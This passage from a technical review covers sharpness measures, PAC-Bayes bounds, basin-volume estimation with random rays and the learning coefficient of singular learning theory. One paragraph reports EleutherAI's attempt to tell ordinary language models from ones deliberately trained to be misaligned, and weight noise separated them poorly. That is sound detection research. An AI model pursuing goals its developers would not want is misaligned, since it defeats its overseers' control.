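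A more ambitious approach is to measure curvature in units set by the Fisher matrix. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define Riemannian sharpness as trace(F⁻¹H). If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones, then at a minimum both F and H turn into J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹ and J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹, and the factors of J cancel in the trace. The proof covers every smooth, invertible change of parameters, including nonlinear ones such as replacing a positive weight w by its logarithm. (The learning coefficient shares this property.)

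But the definition requires F to be invertible. F is not invertible in the two-weight network, because moving along ab = 1 doesn't change the predictions. The same is true of any network with a continuous rescaling symmetry, which is the case the measure was meant to handle. Another problem is that F approaches H when the model fits well. If the two were equal and invertible, F⁻¹H would be the identity matrix, and its trace would be the number of parameters at every minimum.

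Ahmed and colleagues compute a version that uses only the diagonals of the two matrices and adds a small constant to each Fisher entry to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant. With a constant of 0.01, its value is 3.96 at (1, 1) and 3.00 at (10, 0.1).

The Rényi sharpness of Zhang and colleagues is based on each curvature's share pᵢ of the total. Its formula is

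(1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ pᵢ^α

where α is a positive number other than 1 that the experimenter chooses. A larger α gives more weight to the largest curvatures. With α = 2, curvatures of 5 and 5 give −0.69, while 8 and 2 give −0.39. Since only the shares matter, rescaling a whole layer leaves the measure unchanged. This works only for one layer at a time, since in the full Hessian the layers' curvatures change by different factors. Zhang and colleagues also point out that nonlinear changes of parameters alter the measure.

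Some rotations of the weights also preserve a network's function. An attention head multiplies vectors by one matrix and later by another, with no entrywise nonlinearity in between, so the first matrix can rotate the intermediate vector and the second can undo the rotation. For example, suppose a model outputs a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and the target is 1. Rotating both a and b from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) leaves the output at 1 and the Hessian trace at 4, but halves adaptive sharpness for small ρ.

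| Measure | Rescaling a whole layer | Rescaling one neuron | Rotating between two matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and largest eigenvalue | changes | changes | same |
| Adaptive sharpness | same | same | changes |
| Relative flatness | same | changes | same |
| Fisher-Rao norm | same | same | same |
| Riemannian sharpness, as computed | changes | changes | changes |
| Rényi sharpness of one layer | same | changes | same |

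Calling a measure "reparameterization-invariant" is incomplete without saying which reparameterizations leave it unchanged. Invariance also does not guarantee that a measure is useful. Zhang and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a link with generalization.

### The PAC-Bayes argument for flatness

The main theoretical reason to expect flat minima to generalize is a theorem from the PAC-Bayes framework (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It applies to a random choice of network. Let P be a distribution over parameters that the experimenter fixes before seeing the data, and let Q be any other distribution, which may depend on the data. For m training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set:

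average loss on new data under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the theorem is applied to a trained network w, Q is the distribution of w plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and P is the distribution of the initial weights w₀ plus the same noise. The divergence is then |w − w₀|²/(2σ²). The first term on the right is the training loss plus the average-case sharpness.

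More noise makes the divergence smaller but raises the training loss. A flat basin tolerates more noise before the loss rises, so its guarantee is better. Suppose training moved the weights a distance of 10, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If the basin tolerates σ = 0.2, the square root is 0.11. At σ = 0.05 it is 0.45, and at σ = 0.01 it exceeds 2, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

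The theorem requires independent training examples from the same source as the new data. Choosing σ after seeing the data loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that allows a search over up to 20,000 values by adding ln 20,000, or about 10, to the numerator. The guarantee also covers only the noisy networks. Extending it to the trained network means assuming that adding noise to the trained weights doesn't lower the loss on new data, which is plausible at the end of training but not guaranteed.

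A poor bound also does not imply a poor network. In the two-weight example, if w₀ is zero and the noise may raise the loss by 0.01, the quadratic approximation gives a divergence of 200 at (1, 1) and about 500,000 at (10, 0.1). The theorem holds at both points, but its bound is useless at the second, even though the function is the same. Under its assumptions, PAC-Bayes therefore supports the claim that flat minima generalize well, but not the claim that sharp minima generalize badly.

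Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of this kind in which curvature appears only through Rényi sharpness. The original expression contains the log-determinant of H, which they bound by the Rényi sharpness plus n times the logarithm of the trace, for a layer with n weights. They then absorb the trace into a constant, arguing that rescaling can give it any value. The remaining Rényi term has little effect on the bound. It can vary by at most ln n, so with a million weights and 50,000 images, going from the most uneven spectrum to a perfectly even one changes the bound by at most 0.008. The bound therefore does not explain any success Rényi sharpness has in predicting generalization.

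### Correlations across training runs

Most of the empirical evidence comes from training many networks with different settings and checking whether the flatter ones generalize better. In a large 2019 study, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues found that flatness measures were more closely related to generalization than measures based on weight norms, classification margins or the course of optimization. Petzka and colleagues later reported that relative flatness had one of the strongest correlations with generalization.

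Results from 2023 were much less favourable. Andriushchenko and colleagues found little or no correlation between sharpness and generalization on larger datasets and models, even with adaptive sharpness. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue doesn't always predict generalization, including for networks trained by standard methods. Wen, Li and Ma showed that some of the flattest possible solutions fail to generalize.

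Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier measures were at fault. They trained ResNet image classifiers and a small vision transformer on standard image datasets. On the CIFAR datasets, they used 45 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay for each of two optimizers. For every task, they computed the Kendall correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test loss. This correlation is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap, so a value of 0.6 means that the sharper network has the larger gap in 80 per cent of pairs.

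They report that Rényi sharpness had the strongest correlation across their tasks, ahead of the trace, the Fisher-Rao norm and adaptive sharpness. But for each plot they chose the α that gave the highest correlation. They similarly chose the best of 13 values of ρ for worst-case and adaptive sharpness, whereas the trace has no parameter to tune. Picking the best of several correlations favours measures with more settings to try, and a fair test would fix α on one set of networks and evaluate it on another. They offer a rule for choosing α from the shape of a layer's spectrum, with 0.5 and 1.5 as the usual values, and the best α agreed with the rule in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. The results are therefore unlikely to be pure chance, although they checked the rule on the same experiments.

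Ahmed and colleagues also report that their measure tracks generalization where the trace does not. They tested two small networks, a three-layer network for handwritten digits and a light convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They varied the optimizer, batch size and learning rate, and repeated the batch-size runs with three random seeds.

Correlations like these can't show that flatness improves generalization, because a setting such as the learning rate may affect both. Combining different groups of networks can even reverse the correlation. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 240 ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two learning rates, two batch sizes and six combinations of regularization methods. Among the unregularized networks, flatter ones had clearly smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. Among those trained with both data augmentation (random crops and flips of the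 images) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), there was no such pattern. The regularized networks were typically both sharper and more accurate than the unregularized ones.

### Changing how a network is trained

Mason-Williams and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing one part of training at a time. Each of ten baseline networks had a counterpart in every other condition with the same initial weights and the same order of data. All networks trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were as follows (the training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap):

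| Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The methods that improved accuracy, even SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, made the networks sharper by both measures. Weight decay nearly doubled the sharpness but barely changed accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that regularization works by making minima flatter.

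These results are weaker evidence that sharpness helps. The networks trained for the same time but reached different training losses, which strongly affects sharpness under cross-entropy loss. If a two-class network gives probability p to the correct class, the second derivative of the loss with respect to its output score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A separate set of baseline networks in the same study had a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to probabilities around 0.9999. Anything that keeps a network from becoming that confident will raise its measured sharpness.

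None of the invariant measures removes this effect, because they are invariant only to rescalings that preserve the network's function, and a change in confidence changes the function. Doubling the last layer's weights makes the network more confident but leaves every predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. For a correct two-class prediction at p = 0.9999, this doubling reduces relative flatness by a factor of about 2,500.

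Incomplete fitting affected the sharpness measures when Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the radius ρ of SAM. At ρ = 0.0025, the networks were flatter than the baseline (a relative flatness of 22) and slightly more accurate, at 73.3 per cent. At ρ = 0.25, relative flatness rose to 4,876 and accuracy to 83.5 per cent, but training accuracy was only about 93 per cent. At ρ = 0.5, the Fisher-Rao norm was highest and training accuracy was only about 64 per cent. SAM could thus improve accuracy whether it lowered or raised sharpness. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM alone lowered the Fisher-Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43 and raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent.

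A smaller experiment by the same researchers varied sharpness without changing test accuracy. They trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together, with 100 initializations for each spacing. Every network classified both the training and the test points perfectly, yet both invariant measures rose as the gap narrowed. This fits the connection between weights and features, since a smaller shift in the features is enough to cause an error when the classes are closer together. The test points came from the same rings as the training points, so no such shift occurred and the sharper networks were just as accurate.

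They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on increasingly random labels. The Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, while relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47. But they evaluated all the networks on the original labels. A network that has memorised random labels gets most of the original ones wrong, so it isn't at a minimum of the loss used for the measurement. Much of the rise in the norm probably reflects those errors.

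Zhang and colleagues tried to improve networks by penalising Rényi sharpness during training. Over five runs of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.6 per cent with ordinary training, 74.9 with SAM, 75.2 with its adaptive version and 75.7 with their method. But their method replaces the Hessian with squared gradients, which are zero at a minimum even where the curvature isn't. It moves the weights along the gradient, as SAM does, but with a different step length and, when α is below 1, in the opposite direction. The results therefore don't show that lower Rényi sharpness caused the gain in accuracy.

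Han and colleagues (2025) intervened on sharpness more directly in a study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later generalises. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, the study found that stopping relative flatness from decreasing during training hindered the network's transition from memorising to generalising. This is the best evidence for a causal role among these experiments, but constraining relative flatness also restricts the size of the weights and the network's confidence, and either restriction could have caused the delay.

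## Estimating the volume of a basin at a fixed loss tolerance

Curvature gives a basin's volume only if the basin is quadratic all the way to its edge. Another approach is to measure the volume V(ε) directly, by choosing a loss tolerance ε and finding how far the parameters can move in many directions before the loss exceeds it. With millions of parameters, the obvious way of averaging these distances gives a volume that is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. The best current method reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

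### Measuring a basin with random rays

The method comes from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, and Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, refined it. For a network with d parameters, the basic version works as follows:

1. Choose a cost that rises as the parameters move away from the trained setting w₀, and a cutoff ε.
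2. Draw a random direction, with all directions equally likely.
3. Find the radius r at which the cost along that ray reaches ε, using a binary search.
4. Repeat for many directions and multiply the average of r^d by the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius one.

The radius is raised to the power d because each ray represents a thin cone whose volume is proportional to r^d. In two dimensions, if half the rays have length 1 and half have length 2, the area is π × (1² + 2²)/2, or about 7.9.

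Huang and colleagues set the tolerance on the training loss. Scherlis and Belrose set it on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained network's predictions and the altered network's. This divergence requires no labels, and it is zero at w₀ even if training stopped short of a minimum. Like Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of a flat minimum, it also excludes from the basin networks that reach the same loss with different predictions.

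### Why the plain average fails in high dimension

With 1,000 parameters, a ray that is 1 per cent longer than another contributes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as much to the average. With 31 million parameters, this factor has about 134,000 digits. The average then depends almost entirely on the longest ray in the sample, and the rays that would contribute most may be too rare to be sampled at all.

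Suppose a quadratic basin has 1,000 parameters, with a curvature of 100 in 500 directions and 0.01 in the other 500. At a loss tolerance of ε = 0.01, its volume equals that of a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 0.141. But a random direction has components along all 1,000 eigenvectors, and the steep ones determine where the ray leaves the basin, so a typical ray is only 0.020 long. The volume computed from such a ray is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. Sampling more rays hardly helps, because their lengths vary by only about 2 per cent. Using the longest of a thousand rays would typically reduce the error by fewer than 40 orders of magnitude.

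In a quadratic basin, the squared length of a typical ray is about 2εd divided by the trace of the Hessian, so the plain method comes close to measuring the trace. A round basin with 1,000 curvatures of 1 has the same volume as the basin in the example, but its rays are all 0.141 long, so the plain method would wrongly rank it as far larger.

In principle the average of r^d is unbiased, because extremely rare, enormous values make up for the usual shortfall. But researchers work with the logarithm of the volume, and the expected logarithm of the estimate is below the logarithm of the true volume whenever the estimate varies. Large overestimates are very unlikely. Since the estimate is never negative and is correct on average, the probability that it is at least 10^m times too large is at most 1 in 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound.

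### Sending more rays in flat directions

They improve the estimate with a form of importance sampling, which draws the influential cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P that stretches the directions expected to be flat and shrinks the steep ones. They then measure the radius r along the resulting vector v and average r^d/|v|^d instead of r^d. P has determinant one, so it leaves volumes unchanged.

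In the 1,000-parameter example, the ideal P multiplies the flat directions by 10 and the steep ones by 0.1. A typical ray is then about 1.0 long instead of 0.020, and |v| is about 7.1. The ratio r/|v| is 0.141 for every ray, so a single ray gives the exact volume.

The ideal P for a real network is unknown, but the average is unbiased for any positive-definite P with determinant one. A poor choice only leaves more of the underestimation uncorrected. Because large overestimates are so unlikely, the best P is the one that gives the largest estimate, and Scherlis and Belrose tuned their matrices this way.

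Scherlis and Belrose compared several choices of P on a network with 4,810 parameters. A P built from the full Hessian of the KL divergence would be perfect for an exactly quadratic basin, but it gave almost the same result as plain sampling. A P built from only the diagonal of the Hessian did much better, as did one built from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for every parameter. They suspect that the flattest directions close to w₀ are slightly misaligned with the directions in which the basin extends furthest, but they can't explain why the diagonal version avoids the problem.

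Scherlis and Belrose used the Adam version for larger networks. It raised the estimates by several standard deviations of most of the plain samples, so drawing more plain rays would probably not have raised them as much. The estimates are still biased downwards, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how far they are from the true volume.

Thermodynamic integration, a slower method from physics, could be used to check estimates of basin volume. *Perspective* (2017), a review of energy landscapes in machine learning, describes running several random walks inside the basin, each with a different bias. The distances they travel from the minimum can be used to compare the basin's volume with that of a region whose volume is known. Scherlis and Belrose suggest a version for neural networks as a source of ground truth, but leave it to future work.

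### The estimates for trained networks

Some basins have infinite volume. In the handwritten digits Scherlis and Belrose used, several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value. To get a finite number, they weight each point in the basin by the Gaussian distribution from which the initial weights are drawn. The result, which they call the local volume, is the probability that a randomly initialized network would already behave like the trained one to within ε.

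They measured it for three kinds of network, usually with 100 or more rays and a cutoff of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural):

| Network | Parameters | Held-out data used for the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier of handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | 31 million | 20 texts (10,926 tokens) |

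For Pythia, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 39 bits per parameter. Storing each weight exactly in single precision takes only 32 bits, so the estimate is far from the shortest description of the network. The method may be underestimating the volume, or training may have moved the weights to values that are very improbable under the initial distribution.

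Local volume fell during training, as expected if the network was storing more information. For Pythia, it dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly. The plain and improved estimates followed parallel trends.

To compare good and bad generalization, Scherlis and Belrose followed Huang and colleagues in using a "poisoned" network, here a version of the ConvNeXt classifier. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set of images, so the network fitted the ordinary training data but generalized badly. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the normal one, with or without importance sampling. Its volume had been larger for much of training, until around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged.

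The poisoned network also had the smaller volume when Scherlis and Belrose measured both networks on clean training images, where they describe the two networks' behaviour as indistinguishable. This makes lower confidence on held-out images a less likely explanation for the difference, although lower confidence alone can make a network look sharper.

### Cutoff, prior and straight rays

The estimated volume depends heavily on the cutoff ε. For Pythia, it grew roughly as ε^(d/2), as it would if the basin were quadratic. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 then shrinks the volume by 31 million orders of magnitude, so only estimates with the same cutoff are comparable. Very small cutoffs also cause numerical problems. At 10⁻⁶ nats, the poisoned network's estimated volume suddenly collapsed, which Scherlis and Belrose traced to rounding errors in the binary search.

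Singular learning theory gives estimates of the exponent below d/2, and they attribute the difference to their choice of cost or to the Gaussian prior. Measuring along random rays could also produce an exponent of d/2, even if the true exponent were lower. Suppose 500 of 1,000 directions are perfectly flat and the rest are quadratic. Almost every ray has a component in the quadratic directions, so its length grows as √ε and the plain estimate grows as ε⁵⁰⁰. Within a fixed ball, the true volume would grow only as ε²⁵⁰. The observed exponent is therefore weak evidence that the basin has no flat directions.

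The prior affects how the measure responds to rescaling. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) shows that in the two-weight network with minima along ab = 1, the unweighted area that rays can reach is the same from every minimum. This doesn't hold for layers with different numbers of weights. If two consecutive layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, multiplying the first by c and dividing the second by c multiplies the volume by c^(n₁−n₂). When the first layer has 1,000 more weights, c = 10 changes the volume by 1,000 orders of magnitude. Fan and colleagues counter such effects by scaling each random direction to the magnitude of the weights in each layer or filter. With a Gaussian prior, the volume differs between minima even in the two-weight network, because the region around (10, 0.1) is further from the origin than the region around (1, 1) and so receives less probability.

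Straight rays miss any part of the basin that lies around a bend. At a loss tolerance of 0.04, the valley along ab = 1 has infinite area, but rays from (1, 1) cover an area of only 0.68. Fan and colleagues think a local measure may still be more useful, since test loss can vary widely along a connected valley of low training loss. The binary search also assumes that each ray crosses the cutoff once. If a ray leaves the basin and re-enters it, the search may find a later crossing and count the gap as part of the basin, making the estimate too large. The KL cost reduces this risk because it has its minimum at w₀, and Scherlis and Belrose consider the resulting regions more compact than those defined by the loss.

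### Do networks in larger basins generalize better?

Fan and colleagues reproduced the poisoning result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They used 500 plain rays and defined the basin as parameters with a training loss below 0.1. Adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3 per cent of the training set was enough to make the basin noticeably smaller.

Adding correctly labelled training data also made the basin smaller. Networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images reached a test accuracy of 97.7 per cent, against 67.5 per cent for networks trained on only 60, but they had smaller basins when the loss was measured on those 60 images. The same trends appeared with 50 rays and with a cutoff of 0.01.

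Both results make sense if volume reflects how much a network has had to fit, whether or not the labels were right. Mislabelled examples shrank the basin more than the same number of correct ones, which is consistent with their taking more information to store. When the dataset was fixed and only the training method varied, larger basins again went with better accuracy, as usual, and both sharpness-aware minimization and smaller batches led to increases in the two.

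Grokking fits this explanation less well. When Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the basin volume shrank steadily. They cite another study which found that complexity, measured by compression, falls during grokking. Because they used plain rays, their comparisons may also reflect average curvature more than true volume.

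The size of one basin also doesn't determine how likely training is to find a certain kind of solution, since many small basins can add up to a large volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the total volume of all networks with a given training and test accuracy. Each weight in these networks is either +1 or −1, so the volume is the number of such networks. A random walk through the possible networks flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations of accuracies that few networks have, so that it visits rare combinations as often as common ones.

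For their base network on MNIST, the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images was well below that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

| Training images | Most common accuracy | Accuracy after SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The gap narrowed with more data in most of their experiments, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein found that randomly sampled networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD, in experiments with at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and often found that the most common solutions generalized at least as well as those found by SGD. But SGD was still ahead at 600 images, so volume alone does not account for its accuracy. Extending the method would take a lot of computing time, as runs with 300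 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours.

### Attempts to put local volume to use

EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed their method, tested whether local volume could predict how networks learn. The group expected randomly initialized networks with more layers or larger weights to have smaller volumes, since such networks are more complex by other measures, but found no such pattern. On modular addition, networks with ReLU and GELU units had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

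EleutherAI later tried to distinguish ordinary language models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers wouldn't want. Adding noise to the activations separated the two groups well, but adding noise to the weights, as the volume estimate does, separated them poorly. The weight noise changed the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less on average than the ordinary models' behaviour.

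EleutherAI also computed a local volume for each input, hoping that anomalous inputs would have small volumes. They scored detectors by the probability that an anomalous input ranks above a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking inputs by small volume scored 0.38, while the best method based on activations scored 0.76. The group attributed the failures to the difficulty of interpreting parameters and decided not to pursue local volume further.

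## The learning coefficient and its theoretical basis

Estimates of a basin's volume are comparable only at the same tolerance ε, and no value of ε is obviously right. The learning coefficient avoids this choice by describing how fast the volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. Sumio Watanabe introduced it in 2001 as part of singular learning theory, which extends Bayesian statistics to models, such as neural networks, that violate the assumptions of the classical theory.

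### Regular and singular models

A statistical model gives a probability distribution for each setting of its parameters. The model is regular if different settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. Invertibility means that a small movement in any direction changes the predictions to second order. A straight line fitted to points with noise of known size is regular, because every change to its slope or intercept gives a different line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

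Neural networks violate both conditions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, gives a new parameter setting that computes the same function. This violates the first condition but matters little, because a finite number of copies creates no flat directions, as *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) points out. Continuous families of equivalent settings do create flat directions. Rescaling ReLU layers gives one such family, and attention heads have a larger one. A head computes its attention scores from the product of two matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible k × k matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse leaves every score unchanged. This gives the head k² flat directions, where k is its internal dimension.

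Other flat directions exist only at certain parameter settings. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, changing its incoming weights does not affect the loss. Two minima of the same network can therefore differ in how degenerate they are.

### The volume law

For a singular model the basin's volume V(ε) need not shrink as ε^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters. Watanabe showed that, as ε goes to zero,

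V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity, a positive integer. If m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits. Dividing ε by 4 halves the volume when λ = 1/2 and divides it by about a million when λ = 10.

With two parameters, one can check the law by calculating areas. The table does this on the square where x and y run from −1 to 1:

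| Loss | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 | 1 | 1 |
| (x + y)² | 0.040 | 0.00040 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x²y² | 0.22 | 0.0041 | 1/2 | 2 |
| x²y⁴ | 0.76 | 0.080 | 1/4 | 1 |

The basin of x² + y² is a disc of radius √ε, so its area is πε. For (x + y)², it is a strip along the line y = −x, with an area of about 4√ε. The model has two parameters, but only their sum affects the loss, so they count as one. For x²y², the area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). Because of the logarithm, m is 2 and the area shrinks by a factor of 55 between the two tolerances, rather than 100. For x²y⁴, the area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε, and the second term becomes negligible as ε falls.

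The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² has λ = 1/2 at every minimum. Its basin is a strip around the curve ab = 1, about 2√ε/√(a² + b²) wide. The strip is narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but its width is proportional to √ε at both points, so the difference affects only the constant c.

In a regular model, the basin is an ellipsoid whose d axes all shrink in proportion to √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1 at every minimum. If the loss is smooth, it rises no faster than some parabola C·|w − w₀|² near a minimum, so the basin contains a ball of radius √(ε/C), and λ cannot exceed d/2 in any model with d parameters. Researchers therefore often describe 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

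### Finding the exponent with the zeta function

Calculating areas by hand works only for simple losses. The general method uses the zeta function,

ζ(z) = ∫ (L(w) − L(w₀))^z φ(w) dw

where φ is a prior distribution over the parameters. For positive z the integral is finite. As z becomes negative, points with a loss close to the minimum contribute more and more, until the integral diverges. If the volume is cε^λ for ε between 0 and 1, the integral equals cλ/(z + λ), which becomes infinite at z = −λ. The learning coefficient is therefore minus the largest value of z at which ζ has a pole, and m is the order of that pole.

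With a constant prior of 1 on the square, the zeta function of x²y⁴ is 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). Its poles are at −1/2 and −1/4, and the larger one gives λ = 1/4. For x²y², the zeta function is 4/(2z + 1)². Its only pole is at −1/2 and has order 2, so m = 2.

These integrals are easy because each loss is a single product of powers. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, called resolution of singularities, shows that this form is always within reach if the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A suitable change of coordinates, which may need several overlapping pieces called charts, turns the loss above its minimum into

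u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

up to a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also stretches volumes by an amount proportional to |u₁^h₁ · … · u_d^h_d|. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share this value in one chart.

For the loss x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv gives u²(1 + v²), where 1 + v² is never zero, and scales areas by a factor of |u|. The coordinate u therefore has k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Leaving out the area factor would wrongly give 1/2. This calculation is impractical for large models.

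### Free energy and the posterior

Watanabe's main use for λ was in Bayesian learning, which produces a distribution over parameters instead of one trained network. The learner starts from the prior φ(w) and weights each parameter setting by the probability it gives the n training examples. If L_n(w) is the average training loss, this probability is exp(−n·L_n(w)). The resulting distribution is the posterior. The free energy is

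F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

and a model with a lower free energy gives the data a higher probability overall. Watanabe proved that

F_n ≈ n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n

with an error that stays bounded in probability as n grows. For a regular model, the right-hand side is n·L_n(w₀) + (d/2)·log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models.

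The λ·log n term follows from the volume law. The factor exp(−n(L(w) − L(w₀))) is close to 1 where the loss is within about 1/n of its minimum and close to 0 where the loss is much higher. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n·L(w₀)) times V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) is λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n plus a constant. This sketch treats the training loss as equal to the population loss. The difficult part of Watanabe's proof is showing that the random difference between them adds only a bounded amount, even where the Fisher matrix isn't invertible.

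The formula also gives the Bayesian learner's average excess loss when predicting a new example. This loss is about λ/n, the amount by which one more example raises λ·log n. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.05 nats for a regular model with 1,000 parameters and 0.005 nats for a singular model with λ = 50.

### When the posterior changes its preference

Applying the formula separately to the neighbourhoods of two minima gives their relative posterior probabilities. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 510, while solution B has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 500. A's lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.01n nats, and B's lower λ gives it an advantage of 10·log n nats. These are equal when n = 1,000·log n, at about 9,100 examples. At n = 1,000, B's advantage is 69 nats and A's is 10, so B's neighbourhood has more than 10²⁵ times the posterior probability of A's. At n = 20,000, A's neighbourhood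 has more than 10⁴³ times the posterior probability of B's.

The odds are 100 to 1 for B at about 8,600 examples and 100 to 1 for A at about 9,640. Researchers call such an abrupt change a phase transition.

This calculation ignores the constant terms, so the location of the change is less certain than it suggests. If both basins are quadratic in 1,000 directions and all of A's curvatures are twice as large as B's, A's free energy rises by ½ × 1,000 × log 2, or 347 nats, and the change happens at about 45,400 examples. If B's curvatures are twice as large instead, the posterior prefers A at every realistic sample size. For solutions of equal loss, the difference in λ would determine which one the posterior prefers only if n were large enough for λ·log n to outweigh the constants.

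### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model because it depends on all the low-loss parameters. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a minimum w₀ by the same volume law, but count only the low-loss parameters in a small ball around w₀. The global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima.

The ball must be small enough to exclude minima more degenerate than the one at its center. At the point (0, 0.1), the loss x²y⁴ is flat in one direction and quadratic in the other, so the LLC is 1/2. But a ball of radius 0.2 around this point also contains minima with y = 0, where the loss rises only as y⁴. These dominate the volume as the loss threshold shrinks, giving an exponent of 1/4. Lau and colleagues therefore assume, for their version of the free energy formula, that w₀ is at least as degenerate as any other minimum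 in the ball.

The LLC also provably stays the same under any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies each small piece of volume by the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant. Near w₀, this factor lies between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂, so the new volume lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). These bounds leave the exponent λ and the power of the logarithm unchanged. The result covers the rescalings and rotations that alter many measures of sharpness. It holds only in the limit as ε → 0, since the volume at any given ε can change.

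A smooth, invertible change of parameters can change the learning coefficient λ if its inverse is not smooth. For example, substituting w = v³ turns the loss w² into v⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6, because the inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero.

### Where exact values are known

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few families of models. The most useful for neural networks are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn without any nonlinear function between them. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its parameters have many degenerate directions. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024, which Lau and colleagues reproduce. For networks whose layers all have ten inputs and ten outputs, it gives the following values of λ, depending on the rank of the matrix that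 the network has to learn:

| Layers | Parameters | d/2 | λ, rank 10 | λ, rank 5 | λ, rank 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 47 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 45 | 27.5 |

A single layer is a regular model, so its λ is 50 for any target. Ten layers have ten times as many parameters, but λ stays the same or falls. It falls most for low-rank targets, which leave more of the network unused. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

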